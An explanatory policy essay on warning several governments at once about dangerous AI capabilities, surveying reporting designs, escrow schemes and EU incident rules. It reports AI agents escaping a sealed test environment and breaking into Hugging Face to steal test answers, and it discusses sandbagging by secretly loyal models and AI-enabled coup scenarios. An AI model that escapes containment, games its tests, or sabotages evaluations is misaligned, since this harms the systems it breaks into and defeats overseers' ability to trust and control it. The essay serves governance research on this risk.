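# Notifying several governments of dangerous AI capabilities as a safeguard against one captured government

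## The problem of telling only one government

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release, in part to learn whether they have dangerous capabilities. A company that finds one has to decide whom to warn, and the simplest rule is to warn its own government. That rule works if the government acts in good faith. Parallel notification is a proposal for cases where it does not. The developer would send the same warning to several governments at the same time so that no single government could suppress it.

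In a hypothetical case, a company trains a model and, before releasing it, tests it on copies of real corporate and government networks. The model breaks into most of them within hours and without human help. The company reports this to its own country's AI ministry. Two days later, a senior official orders the company to tell nobody else, delay the release, and give a state agency private use of the model. The official's superiors want the capability for themselves. The company obeys because the law requires it to. Hospitals, banks and foreign governments go on running software that the model can break, and nobody outside the company and a few offices in the capital knows that the software needs fixing.

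The hacking ability is the most realistic part of this scenario. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) recounts how Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, slowed the release of its Mythos 5 model in spring 2026 because of the model's abilities in cyber operations. In June, officials from the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that AI was about to greatly strengthen offensive hacking, according to Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026). The order of silence is hypothetical, although the US government did keep American models from foreign testers in 2026.

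The home government is the government of the country where the developer is based, and the developer must obey its orders. A captured government is one led or controlled by people who gain from hiding or exploiting a warning. A government can be captured in this sense without being a dictatorship. Ministers gain from silence if they want a new tool for their spies, or if they fear what the news would do to an election or a favoured company. The same cabinet might handle a warning about biological weapons honestly and hide one about hacking.

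Governments can also have good reasons to ask for silence, above all to give software makers time to fix flaws before criminals learn of them. Developers would find it hard to tell such a request from a dishonest one, and few would want to tell their own government that they suspect it. If they routinely notify several governments at once, they don't have to judge their own government's motives, and notifying the others doesn't imply that they suspect any particular government.

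A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause severe harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws at scale, whether or not harm has occurred. An incident is a harmful event or near miss that has already happened. In the invented case, the company found a dangerous capability; if someone had used the model to shut down a hospital, that would have been an incident. Dangerous capabilities are much easier to keep secret than incidents. An incident usually has witnesses, such as hospital staff who notice that their computers have stopped, but when a capability is found in a laboratory test, only the developer's staff and anyone they tell know about it.

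### AI safety institutes and their network

A recipient is any government body or international organisation that receives a warning. The obvious candidates are the AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models. Britain set up the first in 2023 and has since renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave it the task of examining and testing new types of AI so that officials would understand what each new model could do. The UK AISI describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models before and after release, and its stated work includes informing policymakers in Britain and allied governments about emerging capabilities and risks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting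 for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) lists its main concerns as cyberthreats, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour. The article also quotes an Australian researcher on how the institute became a template for other countries. Australia opened its own centre in 2026.

These bodies have expertise but little power. The British trade association techUK (2024) noted that the institute is not a regulator and treats its test results as early warning signs rather than certificates of safety.

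The American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026 it announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, along with renegotiated versions of its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Its name recently changed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI.

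According to a November Associated Press story, which ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), the US center has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute gets, and has stopped publishing its research. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, the next resigned after a few months, and nobody has held the post permanently since. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that findings could change or disappear as officials pass them upward, while others think that closeness to the president might bring the center more prominence and money. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had still not released it in September, according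 to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

This shows that a national institute has little independence from the leaders above it, though it is not evidence that anyone in Washington has buried a warning. A developer that reports to its home institute has in practice reported to its home government, and if that government is captured, the institute cannot be relied on to object.

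The institutes already have an international network, but nothing in its published work provides for sending warnings through it. The American government launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024 and served as its first chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

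The network's new name describes its work accurately. In February 2026 it published points of agreement and open questions about automated testing, which NIST announced in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. In July, around a gathering in Seoul, it completed its first guidance for outside testers, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). The guidance covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full ability and keeping proper logs, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). This groundwork is useful because a foreign institute will trust a warning more readily if it recognises the test behind it. But the network is still far from offering a phone number that a worried developer could call, and it might need more administrative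 capacity to run one. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* suggested joint funding as a way to give it a secretariat.

Governments do share findings in smaller groups. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out an October 2026 agreement between Britain and Canada to exchange information on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, with sensitive reports going through Five Eyes channels. Such arrangements can support relay notification, in which the developer tells its home government and that government decides whether to pass the warning on. This may work well between governments that trust one another. It fails in the hypothetical case because the people who decide whether to pass the warning on want it kept quiet.

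### Why heads of state are on the list of suspects

How seriously to take the invented case depends on how likely leaders are to exploit a capability rather than just mishandle it. The most developed argument that they might is in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in April 2025 by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of very advanced AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* is about systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and are far more capable than any that existed when it was published.

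Ordinary coups need people. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. AI that can do their jobs removes that check, and Forethought identifies three ways this could help a small group take power. Institutions could staff themselves with AI systems that obey one leader, someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that appear to serve everybody, or a few people could have sole access to the most powerful AI capabilities. Each makes the others easier. For instance, a leader with sole access to the best AI could use its advice to work out how to get obedient systems into the army.

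Forethought considers leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials the most likely to try to seize power with AI. It includes heads of state largely because of powers they already hold. A president who commands the armed forces has a respectable reason to ask that military AI follow presidential orders. A president can also have obedient AI systems take over the work of officials who might object. And a president can cite national security to demand access to a company's most dangerous models, which the company's staff would find hard to refuse even if they wanted to.

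One of Forethought's scenarios resembles the invented case. In it, a government centralizes AI development, citing national security, and restricts the most dangerous capabilities, but the president and a few other senior officials keep the best hacking tools. Meanwhile, the army replaces soldiers with robots. When the legislature resists, the president hacks the robots, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law. The president would not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

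Much of this is open to doubt, especially that any army would hand itself over to robots with so few safeguards. Forethought answers that a war, or the fear of one, could rush the decision. But the argument for parallel notification doesn't depend on a robot coup. It holds if a government would rather have a capability for itself than let others defend against it, and the hacking ability alone is enough to tempt one.

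### What Forethought recommends, and where it stops

The relevant remedy is to spread knowledge and access. Forethought wants AI companies to disclose what their models can do, including models used only internally, how they use them, and what safeguards they have. Ideally, companies would make all of this public. Where publication would endanger security, Forethought considers it essential that several trusted groups still get the information: a significant number of the company's employees, officials in the executive, legislators from all major parties, and expert bodies such as AI safety institutes and independent auditors. It also recommends legal protection and secure channels for whistleblowers as a failsafe.

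How widely to share access to the capabilities themselves also depends on the danger. Hacking tools should go first to the people who secure critical systems, and several parties should watch in case someone exploits flaws instead of repairing them. Tools for political strategy should go to almost everyone.

Foreign governments have a mostly minor role in this scheme. Allied countries would receive information only "where possible", and are listed alongside academics, civil society representatives and journalists. If companies cannot publish their strategy tools, Forethought would have them share the tools with foreign governments, among others, and an appendix includes officials of trusted foreign governments and international organisations among the possible recipients. Ideally, Forethought would also have allied nations help oversee any single national AI project. It suggests that countries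 could share decisions about AI through agreements like the Quebec Agreement, the wartime pact between Britain and the United States on nuclear weapons.

Forethought does not propose a duty to notify foreign governments of a dangerous capability, or a channel for doing so. It also does not specify which findings would call for a warning or set a deadline. It mentions AI safety institutes without saying whether foreign ones count. Anyone who cites it in support of parallel notification is extending its reasoning.

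Still, it is natural to extend Forethought's proposal to foreign governments, because most of the recipients it treats as essential live under the home government's laws, and some work for that government. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards, but hopes they would help anyway, partly because many would-be usurpers act only when they see an opportunity. A warning that has already reached London and Tokyo is harder to undo, because the home government cannot make foreign officials forget it.

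However, company leaders would have to send the warning, and they are on Forethought's list too. An executive who wants to keep a capability for personal use can leave it unreported or, as Forethought points out, have a secretly loyal model underperform on its tests. Parallel notification therefore protects against a bad government when the company is honest, but it does nothing against a dishonest company unless somebody else can check.

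### The four steps of a warning

A warning has to get through four steps before it does any good: the trigger, the sending, the receipt and the action.

The trigger is the finding or event that obliges a developer to send a warning. In the invented case, the model breaks into most networks, which is clearly alarming. Real test results are less clear. A model might succeed against half the networks, or only with an expert's help, and a company under commercial pressure has an incentive to interpret a vague threshold in its own favour. A company also has nothing to report if it never runs the test.

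Relay and parallel notification differ in when the company sends its warnings, which affects whether an order of silence can stop them. Under relay, the company must tell its home government and wait, so the order can arrive before other governments are warned. Under parallel notification, the company sends every message within the same hour, so the order comes too late, though the company may by then have broken a secrecy law. A compromise is to give the home government a head start, a fixed period in which it alone has the warning. This leaves time to fix the problem in good faith, but it also gives a captured government time to stop the remaining messages.

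For a warning to work, someone who receives it must have permission to read it, and must understand and believe it. A short report that a model can break into most networks is hard to assess without the test records, and harder without the model, which is why Forethought insists that auditors have enough access to verify what companies tell them. The recipient may also be captured, and a foreign government that learns of a powerful hacking tool could want one too.

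A foreign institute is less able to act on a notification because it has no authority over a developer in another country. It could not make the company in the invented case lock its model away. But without the consent of the developer's home government, it could have its own government tell hospitals and banks which kinds of flaw the model exploits, so that they start repairing them.

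## Proposed designs for telling several governments at once

Most proposed schemes for reporting dangerous capabilities are designed to keep one government well informed, usually the American one. A few people have proposed international bodies, but these would mostly receive reports from governments rather than developers. Explicit proposals for developers themselves to warn several governments at once appear to be rare.

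The designs differ in what triggers a report, who sends it, what it contains, who receives it and when, and who can stop it. The last difference matters most if the home government is captured, but it usually depends on the other four.

### Relay designs

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, designed a detailed relay after interviewing 66 experts. The idea comes from cybersecurity, where a researcher who finds a software flaw often tells the maker, or a trusted go-between, some time before telling the public, so the maker can fix it before criminals hear of it. In the AI version, a "finder" reports a capability to a coordinator, preferably an office of the US government. The coordinator sorts the reports and sends the serious ones to "defenders", the agencies, companies and others who can reduce the harm. O'Brien and colleagues expected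 most early reports to come from five to ten leading companies. They estimated that an office of 15 people could handle between 100 and 1,000 reports a year for about $8 million.

The trigger for reporting is a definition borrowed from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The definition covers models that perform very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and evading human control. Many of the interviewees independently complained that definitions like this are too vague. A vague definition can lead some companies to report everything to avoid liability, and others to hold back for fear that a report falls outside the legal protections.

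One of their worked examples nearly matches the invented case. Partway through training, a company finds that its model can discover and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure without help. It tells the coordinator, which tells CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. CISA checks the result, finds it alarming and alerts the National Security Council, which advises the president. Federal agencies then work with the company, using the model to find infrastructure flaws and repair them. A year later a hostile country builds a similar model, but its attacks on American infrastructure achieve very little.

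Suppose the president and White House advisers want the capability for themselves. The company still reports it, the coordinator passes the report on, and CISA's staff are alarmed, but the warning goes no further than the National Security Council. The White House classifies the finding, tells the agencies to leave the flaws alone and gives the model to an intelligence service. An honest coordinator could do little to stop this. O'Brien and colleagues wanted the office to be impartial, with funding and staffing that protect its independence, but the four places they suggested putting it are all in the Commerce, Homeland Security and Energy departments, which answer to the president.

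In this design, foreign governments learn of a capability only if Washington chooses to tell them. O'Brien and colleagues say one possible response to a report is to pass information to governments the capability might affect, such as the Five Eyes partners. They also suggest that the United States could credibly signal that it does not intend to use the capability as a weapon. A captured government would not take either step. The scheme also limits knowledge of a capability to people who need it, to give defenders as much time as possible. This is sensible while defenders are working, but it would also help a cover-up, because hardly anyone else would know there was something to ask about.

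O'Brien and colleagues were not trying to guard against a captured White House. They described their scheme as a minimum for information-sharing, so a developer could follow it and also warn the British government.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sharing the information more widely. Under its framework, a developer sends commercially sensitive details, such as how it trains its models, only to government bodies. It sends evidence of dangerous capabilities, test results and incident records to other developers and independent experts as well. A developer receives other companies' reports only if it contributes its own, which gives companies a reason to join.

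They name both American and British bodies as suitable recipients, including the two countries' AI safety institutes, but their discussion of recipients does not address whether one company should report to both countries. They also say that a government recipient needs good information security, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. By independence, they mean the motivation to respond impartially, which a captured government lacks.

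If the company tells a captured government first, that government can block the other reports by ordering the company to stay silent. If the company sends all the reports at once, some recipients may be abroad, since Kolt and colleagues hoped that all developers of the most advanced models would take part, wherever they work. A French company in the scheme could then learn of an American model's hacking ability and tell the French government. This route is unreliable, however, because the French company is a competitor, has promised to protect what it receives, and might prefer to copy the capability.

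A third proposal is much simpler. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers quickly tell their "home governments" about potentially catastrophic risks that emerge or grow because AI has sped up their research. The recommendation covers models that a company uses only internally. The paper came out of a two-day workshop of 20 people, and Clymer, Duan and their colleagues work at American, Canadian and Chinese institutions. Telling one's own government may have been the most that such an international group could agree on.

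They want companies to be ready for this before AI agents can rapidly improve to catastrophic capabilities, for example within a year, with modest computing power and help from only a handful of people. Catastrophic capabilities are those that could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. But they present this threshold as a way of communicating, not as a trigger for action, so each company would decide for itself when to start reporting.

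If the home government is captured, this design fails faster than the others. The company discovers the capability in a model that no customer or foreign tester has seen, and tells only the home government, which orders it to keep quiet. Clymer and colleagues point out that when they wrote, the American and British institutes had no way to track models that companies used only internally. They also suggest that governments might need new legal powers to intervene quickly, and a captured government could use those powers to take the model.

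Companies' promises have followed the same pattern. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google DeepMind half marks for promising to "aim to" share information with "appropriate government authorities" if a model posed a serious, unmitigated risk. The information might include the model's relevant characteristics, test results and the company's plans for reducing the risk. This wording allows the company to tell a foreign government but doesn't require it to. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), Anthropic's policy committed it to notifying a relevant American body.

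### Parallel notification to national institutes

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals published since 2023 and recommends that an international network of AI safety institutes oversee all development above a certain scale. Auditors would examine each model, along with the company's security and management, and the network could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. This comes close to parallel notification, though the paper doesn't propose it, because foreign institutes would routinely see the evidence without having to wait for a warning. The governments concerned would first have to agree to give up a good deal of control.

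The existing network offers much less. Under the mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, members would share results from their domestic evaluations "as appropriate". Each member judges what is appropriate, so this is effectively relay notification.

Developers could also work directly with defenders abroad. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls on AI, urges governments that host leading developers to encourage schemes that keep models available to cybersecurity agencies and operators of critical systems in allied countries. An allied agency that can use a model can find out what it does without being notified. But the encouragement would come from the home government, which could withdraw it.

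Nobody seems to have published a full design for notifying several governments in parallel. Under such a design, the company and the recipients would have to agree on the trigger in advance, because if Washington and Tokyo interpreted a threshold differently, they would argue about it when there was no time to. They would also have to fix the list of recipients in advance. Otherwise, the company would have to decide under pressure, after a discovery, which governments it trusts.

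The contents of the notice are harder to settle, because it has to persuade a foreign expert without teaching a thief how to repeat the result. A short notice could state what kind of capability the company found, how the company tested for it, how often the model succeeded and whether anyone outside the company has access. Recipients could then request test records through a secure channel. In the invented case, the company would report that a model had broken into most of the networks in a realistic test without human help, but would leave out the flaws the model had used.

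Since the company would send every copy within the same hour, a captured government would have to act beforehand to stop them, either by forbidding all foreign notices or by pressing the company not to run the test. Forbidding all foreign notices is more conspicuous than a private order about one model, especially if the company has publicly promised to send them. Foreign governments would at least know they could no longer rely on the company to warn them. Whether existing secrecy laws already give the home government this power is a separate legal question.

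Parallel notification would also embarrass a company in front of several governments when it raises a false alarm, whereas relay notification would embarrass it in front of only one. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model might answer hard questions about biology and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. A cautious trigger will therefore produce false alarms. The added embarrassment would give companies a respectable reason to argue for a higher threshold, and they would probably do so.

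### International bodies

Developers could notify an international body instead of a list of foreign institutes. Three proposals show that it matters a great deal whether developers report to that body directly or through a state.

*Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) came from a Venice meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which brings together scientists from China and the West. Participants included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, according to the press release, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. The participants called for an international body that would bring national AI safety authorities together and make sure that each state had a minimum set of measures, including a model register, disclosure rules, and tripwires, which are preset warning signs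 that call for a response. The national authorities would also draw up a global contingency plan for severe incidents.

Developers, however, would answer to their domestic authorities. A company whose model passed an early-warning threshold, a capability level set below the dangerous one, would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. In the hypothetical case, the company would submit its evidence to the AI ministry, whose officials would attend the international body's meetings without mentioning it.

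The scientists in Venice recognized that states might not be honest with one another. They called for funding research into methods that would let states check the claims of developers and "potentially other states", through independent audits, tamper-resistant software records and special features on AI chips. The statement does not assume that these methods already exist, but if they matured, a captured government would find it harder to hide a warning.

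*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would deliberately certify countries rather than companies, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards for countries' aviation regulators and audits them. A company planning to train a model with more than about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a rough measure of scale, would first send its domestic regulator information, including its training procedure, data and hardware. Countries in the scheme would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries.

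This arrangement is meant to protect secrets. Trager and colleagues argue that international inspectors who examined the most advanced companies closely enough to judge their safety would probably also learn how to build the systems. That knowledge could then spread to other states. Leaving inspection to the home government keeps the knowledge in the country, but it also means that other governments don't get the warnings.

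Certification gives the home government some reason to be honest, since a country could lose its certificate and its access to markets if the organisation found out it was hiding dangers. Smaller countries could ask the organisation to monitor their companies directly, and states could make such monitoring a condition of trade, though Trager and colleagues expect that to be controversial. The warnings that matter most would come from the states with the most advanced companies, and Trager and colleagues assume those states will do their own regulating.

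The scheme's second gap is that it applies only to civilian AI, which excludes systems built under the direct authority of the state for military or intelligence purposes. The official in the invented case wants to give a state agency private use of the model. If the government took over the project entirely, it could argue that the international rules no longer applied.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest towards removing the home government's control. It drafts a treaty, led by the United States and China, to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. They also presented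 the proposal at a 2026 conference, without the full draft text.

Under the draft, a state must report any training run above 10²² operations to an international technical body before the run begins, and must include all the code and data and an estimate of the computation. Runs above 10²⁴ operations are forbidden, apart from exceptions that the body may authorise. Trager and colleagues' plan starts licensing at that same scale, and the draft's ban would cover models that already existed in 2025, such as the Chinese DeepSeek-R1. The state still sends the report, but American and Chinese inspectors must be present at the training site, and both must approve the run in writing. The technical body can also ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities.

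Of these proposals, this one comes closest to having two governments learn of a danger together. The technical body must give everything it receives, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. If either government were captured, it could not easily hide a declared training run from the other. The rivalry between them serves the purpose that Kolt and colleagues hoped a recipient's independence would serve.

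Other countries would be in a weaker position. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, decides which other members may see sensitive information in its meetings. Each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions, and a surprise inspection of a suspected site needs the whole Council's agreement. A captured superpower therefore could not hide a declared run from the other, but it could stop the technical body from acting on the information. If the two governments agreed to keep a capability for themselves, no third government would have a right to know about it.

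Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They also concede that it would open some paths to authoritarian abuse, though they believe the present course opens more. They designed the agreement to prevent superintelligence, not to circulate warnings about hacking. It is relevant here as evidence that warnings can bypass the home government only if foreign inspectors are on site.

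### Escrow

In escrow, a third party holds something until an agreed condition is met. An escrowed warning could give the home government a head start without letting it suppress the warning. The developer would write the full warning, encrypt it and give copies to custodians in several countries, who could not yet read them. On the same day, it would send the home government a readable copy.

In the simplest version, the file opens after a set time, such as 60 days. This gives an honest government time to repair software, and the file still opens if the government is dishonest. The design works only if the developer cannot cancel the release, because otherwise the home government would order it to. Any extension should need the consent of custodians abroad, who would want to see evidence that repairs were under way. The developer also has to deposit the file before the home government hears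 anything, or at the same moment, because otherwise the government would order it to stay silent and the file would never be deposited.

The alternative is to open the file when enough key-holders agree. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979. Suppose the key is a number, and a straight line on a graph crosses the vertical axis at that number. Each key-holder receives one other point on the line. One key-holder alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere, but any two can draw the line and find the key. To require three key-holders, the developer replaces the line with a curve that takes three points to determine, and the method extends to any number.

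Requiring more key-holders to open the file makes it harder to steal but easier to suppress. If any *k* of *n* key-holders can open it, suppressing it requires control of *n* − *k* + 1 of them, while stealing its contents requires *k*. With five key-holders, if three are needed to open the file, either task requires control of three. If only two are needed, a captured government must control four to suppress the warning, but a spy needs only two to read it early.

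Key-holders must decide whether to open a warning they cannot read, a problem that a timer avoids. The developer could label the file with the type of danger and its severity, but a label such as "hacking, severe" is already a warning, and a captured government would object to it almost as much as to the full text. Without a label, key-holders might wait for signs of trouble, such as unexplained attacks on hospitals, and by then the warning would have lost most of its value. But a 60-day timer leaves hospitals exposed for a long time if the home government is not repairing anything. It seems best to combine the two, so that the file opens on a fixed date unless enough key-holders agree to wait, and a smaller group can open it sooner in an emergency.

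### Who controls the trigger

The designs differ widely in who receives a warning, and much less in where it begins.

| Design | Trigger | Sender | Contents | Recipients and timing | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Dangerous capability | Developer or another finder | Evidence of the capability | US coordinator, then agencies; other governments if Washington chooses | US government |
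| Kolt and colleagues | Test results, incidents, dangerous capabilities | Developer | Test results with data and code; incident records | Government bodies, contributing developers, outside experts | Home government, if its order precedes the sending |
| Clymer and colleagues | Potentially catastrophic risk from AI-accelerated research | Developer | Risks seen in released and internal models | Home government, rapidly | Home government |
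| Parallel notification | Test result agreed in advance | Developer | Short notice, then records on request | Fixed list of governments, within the same hour | Home government, only by acting beforehand |
| IDAIS | Early-warning threshold | Developer | Safety case | Domestic authority, which meets others in an international body | Home government |
| Trager and colleagues | Training above about 10²⁴ operations | Developer | Training procedure, data, hardware | Domestic regulator, before training | Home government |
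| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²² operations | State | Code, data, estimated computation | Technical body before training, then the US and China | Neither superpower can hide a declared run; either can veto action |
| Escrow | Same as the design it joins | Developer | Full warning, encrypted | Home government at once; others on a date or by key-holders' vote | Enough key-holders acting together |

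In most rows, the notification chain begins with the developer, so a company that colludes with a captured government can defeat the design however many recipients it has. If the company in the invented case had colluded with the official before running the test, it would have sent no notice abroad and put no file in escrow, and the foreign institutes would have assumed that no dangerous capability had been found.

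A company could avoid notifying governments without lying. It could skip the test, or run it on an unfinished version of the model or without the tools a real attacker would use. The wording of a promise to notify can also give it a reason not to. Google DeepMind's promise applies once the company itself judges that the risk is both material and unmitigated, and a company that wanted to stay quiet could usually point to some mitigation. A legal duty to report replaces the promise, but the company often still makes the judgement.

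One remedy is to lower the reporting threshold. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a study of how to make a government-led project to build very advanced AI safer, argues that staff should have to report a capability well before its risk becomes unacceptable. The same reasoning applies to private companies. A dangerous result would then be far above the threshold, making it harder to explain away than a borderline one, and early reports would reach people before the capability is worth hiding. A lower threshold would also cause more false alarms.

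Another design uses a trigger that outsiders can measure. The owner of a data centre can tell roughly how much computation a customer has bought, and Trager and colleagues would require data centres to report customers who train the most advanced models. But the amount of computation is a poor guide to what a model can do. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to set limits by capability, but chose computation because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A capability threshold would identify the danger more directly, but usually only the people who run the test know that a model has crossed it.

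The remaining option is for someone other than the developer to run the test. O'Brien and colleagues include independent researchers among their finders, along with outside evaluators such as METR, an American organisation that has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. If an evaluator had its own duty to report, and sent its findings to the same recipients as the developer, the captured government would have to silence two organisations. A company that planned to hide a result would also risk being contradicted by the evaluator's report, which might persuade it to be honest from the start.

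Evaluators in 2024 were badly placed to notify governments. O'Brien and colleagues found that many had signed non-disclosure agreements, that they had no whistleblower protection, and that no government office had a clear way to receive voluntary reports. If an evaluator and a company disagreed about how serious a finding was, nobody was responsible for settling the dispute. Some tests also carry legal risks, since a model might reveal classified information about nuclear weapons and the evaluator could commit an offence by receiving it. Independent researchers without a contract can generally test a model only after its release, which is too late if a government wants to keep a capability in the laboratory.

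Before testing starts, a contract could require the evaluator to notify named governments if the model crosses a set threshold. IDAIS called on states to require independent audits before release, with enough access to a developer's staff, systems and records to check its claims. Who appoints the auditor matters, because an evaluator that developers choose and pay may hesitate to send a warning that could lose it future work. *Sovereign by necessity?* proposes liability protection for developers that disclose, along with secure channels and formal reporting regimes, so that defenders do not depend on one company's voluntary disclosure. Evaluators would need similar liability protection.

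An evaluator could also send every recipient a short report each month, even when it had found nothing, so that a missing report would be a reason to ask questions. To hide a finding, a captured government would then have to make the evaluator send a false report, and more people would refuse to lie than would refuse to stay silent.

The evaluator's location matters as much as its independence. METR is subject to American orders, just like the companies it tests. A foreign government's institute is not subject to them, and if it tests the model itself, it can find dangerous capabilities without a warning from anyone. But it needs access to the model, which the developer's home government may be able to cut off.

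## Which governments developers must notify today

A large American developer of AI models must report to the European Union and California, and from January 2027 it must also report to New York and Illinois. In October 2026 the White House began demanding reports too. Britain tests many of the same models under voluntary agreements. If a model causes serious harm, several of these governments should learn of it directly from the developer within days. But nearly all of these duties start with an incident, so finding a dangerous capability in testing usually does not trigger them.

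### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based. For the most powerful models, Article 55 requires the developer to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" what it knows about serious incidents (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and sometimes to national authorities.

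The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the definition covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law on fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A model's ability to cause these harms is not a serious incident if none of them has occurred.

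The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets the exact deadlines. Companies can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the Act, though they may use other methods (ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Each deadline runs from when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. The company must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

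The five-day category is wider than the Act's own definition, and the difference soon mattered. In July 2026, agents built on two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models, to steal the answers to their test (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), the office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. It remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report at all, because nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, and the Commission's guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches is not binding.

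OpenAI filed again in September, over the hijacking of a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* places the hijacking among the incidents that produce no damage. So an American company has twice reported to a foreign regulator when it could at least arguably have stayed silent. The AI Office had gained the power to enforce the rules before the second report, on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

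The Code also requires signatories, whether or not harm has occurred, to give the AI Office a Model Report on each model they release. The report must include all test results that bear on the model's risks and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. In the invented case, the hacking results would belong in this report. But the report is due only when the company puts the model on the market, and the AI Office can allow another 15 business days if the company acts in good faith and sends an interim version. The official in that case ordered the company to delay the release, so no report is due while the model stays in the laboratory.

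The European Commission gets some advance notice of unreleased models. Article 52 of the Act requires a company to notify the Commission when a model crosses the threshold for "systemic risk", which depends mainly on the amount of computation used to train it. Under the Commission's Code, each company must also state in its safety framework when it expects a model to exceed the highest risk tier its models have reached so far, and describe in each Model Report, in general terms, how future models' capabilities may differ. A company normally has to update the report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. A careful reader at the Commission might infer from this information that a company expects a strong hacking model soon, but not that the company already has one.

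The framework must also describe any process by which outside parties, including governments, influence decisions to develop or release a model. The AI Office should therefore learn of any standing arrangement for a home government to hold back releases, but the rule would not cover a private order from one official.

The Code lets a company black out parts of a Model Report if national security laws that apply to it require this, so a captured government could classify the hacking result and have the company remove it. The AI Office would still see that something was missing. But for incident reports, the Code mentions only redactions that EU law requires. An American company under an American secrecy order would have to break either its commitment under the Code or American law, and the Code does not resolve this conflict.

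Article 78 of the Act protects the confidentiality of information the AI Office receives. It also lets the Commission and member states share information with countries outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements, as Arnold and Llerena note, so the Commission could pass a warning on to the British or Japanese government.

### California, New York and Illinois

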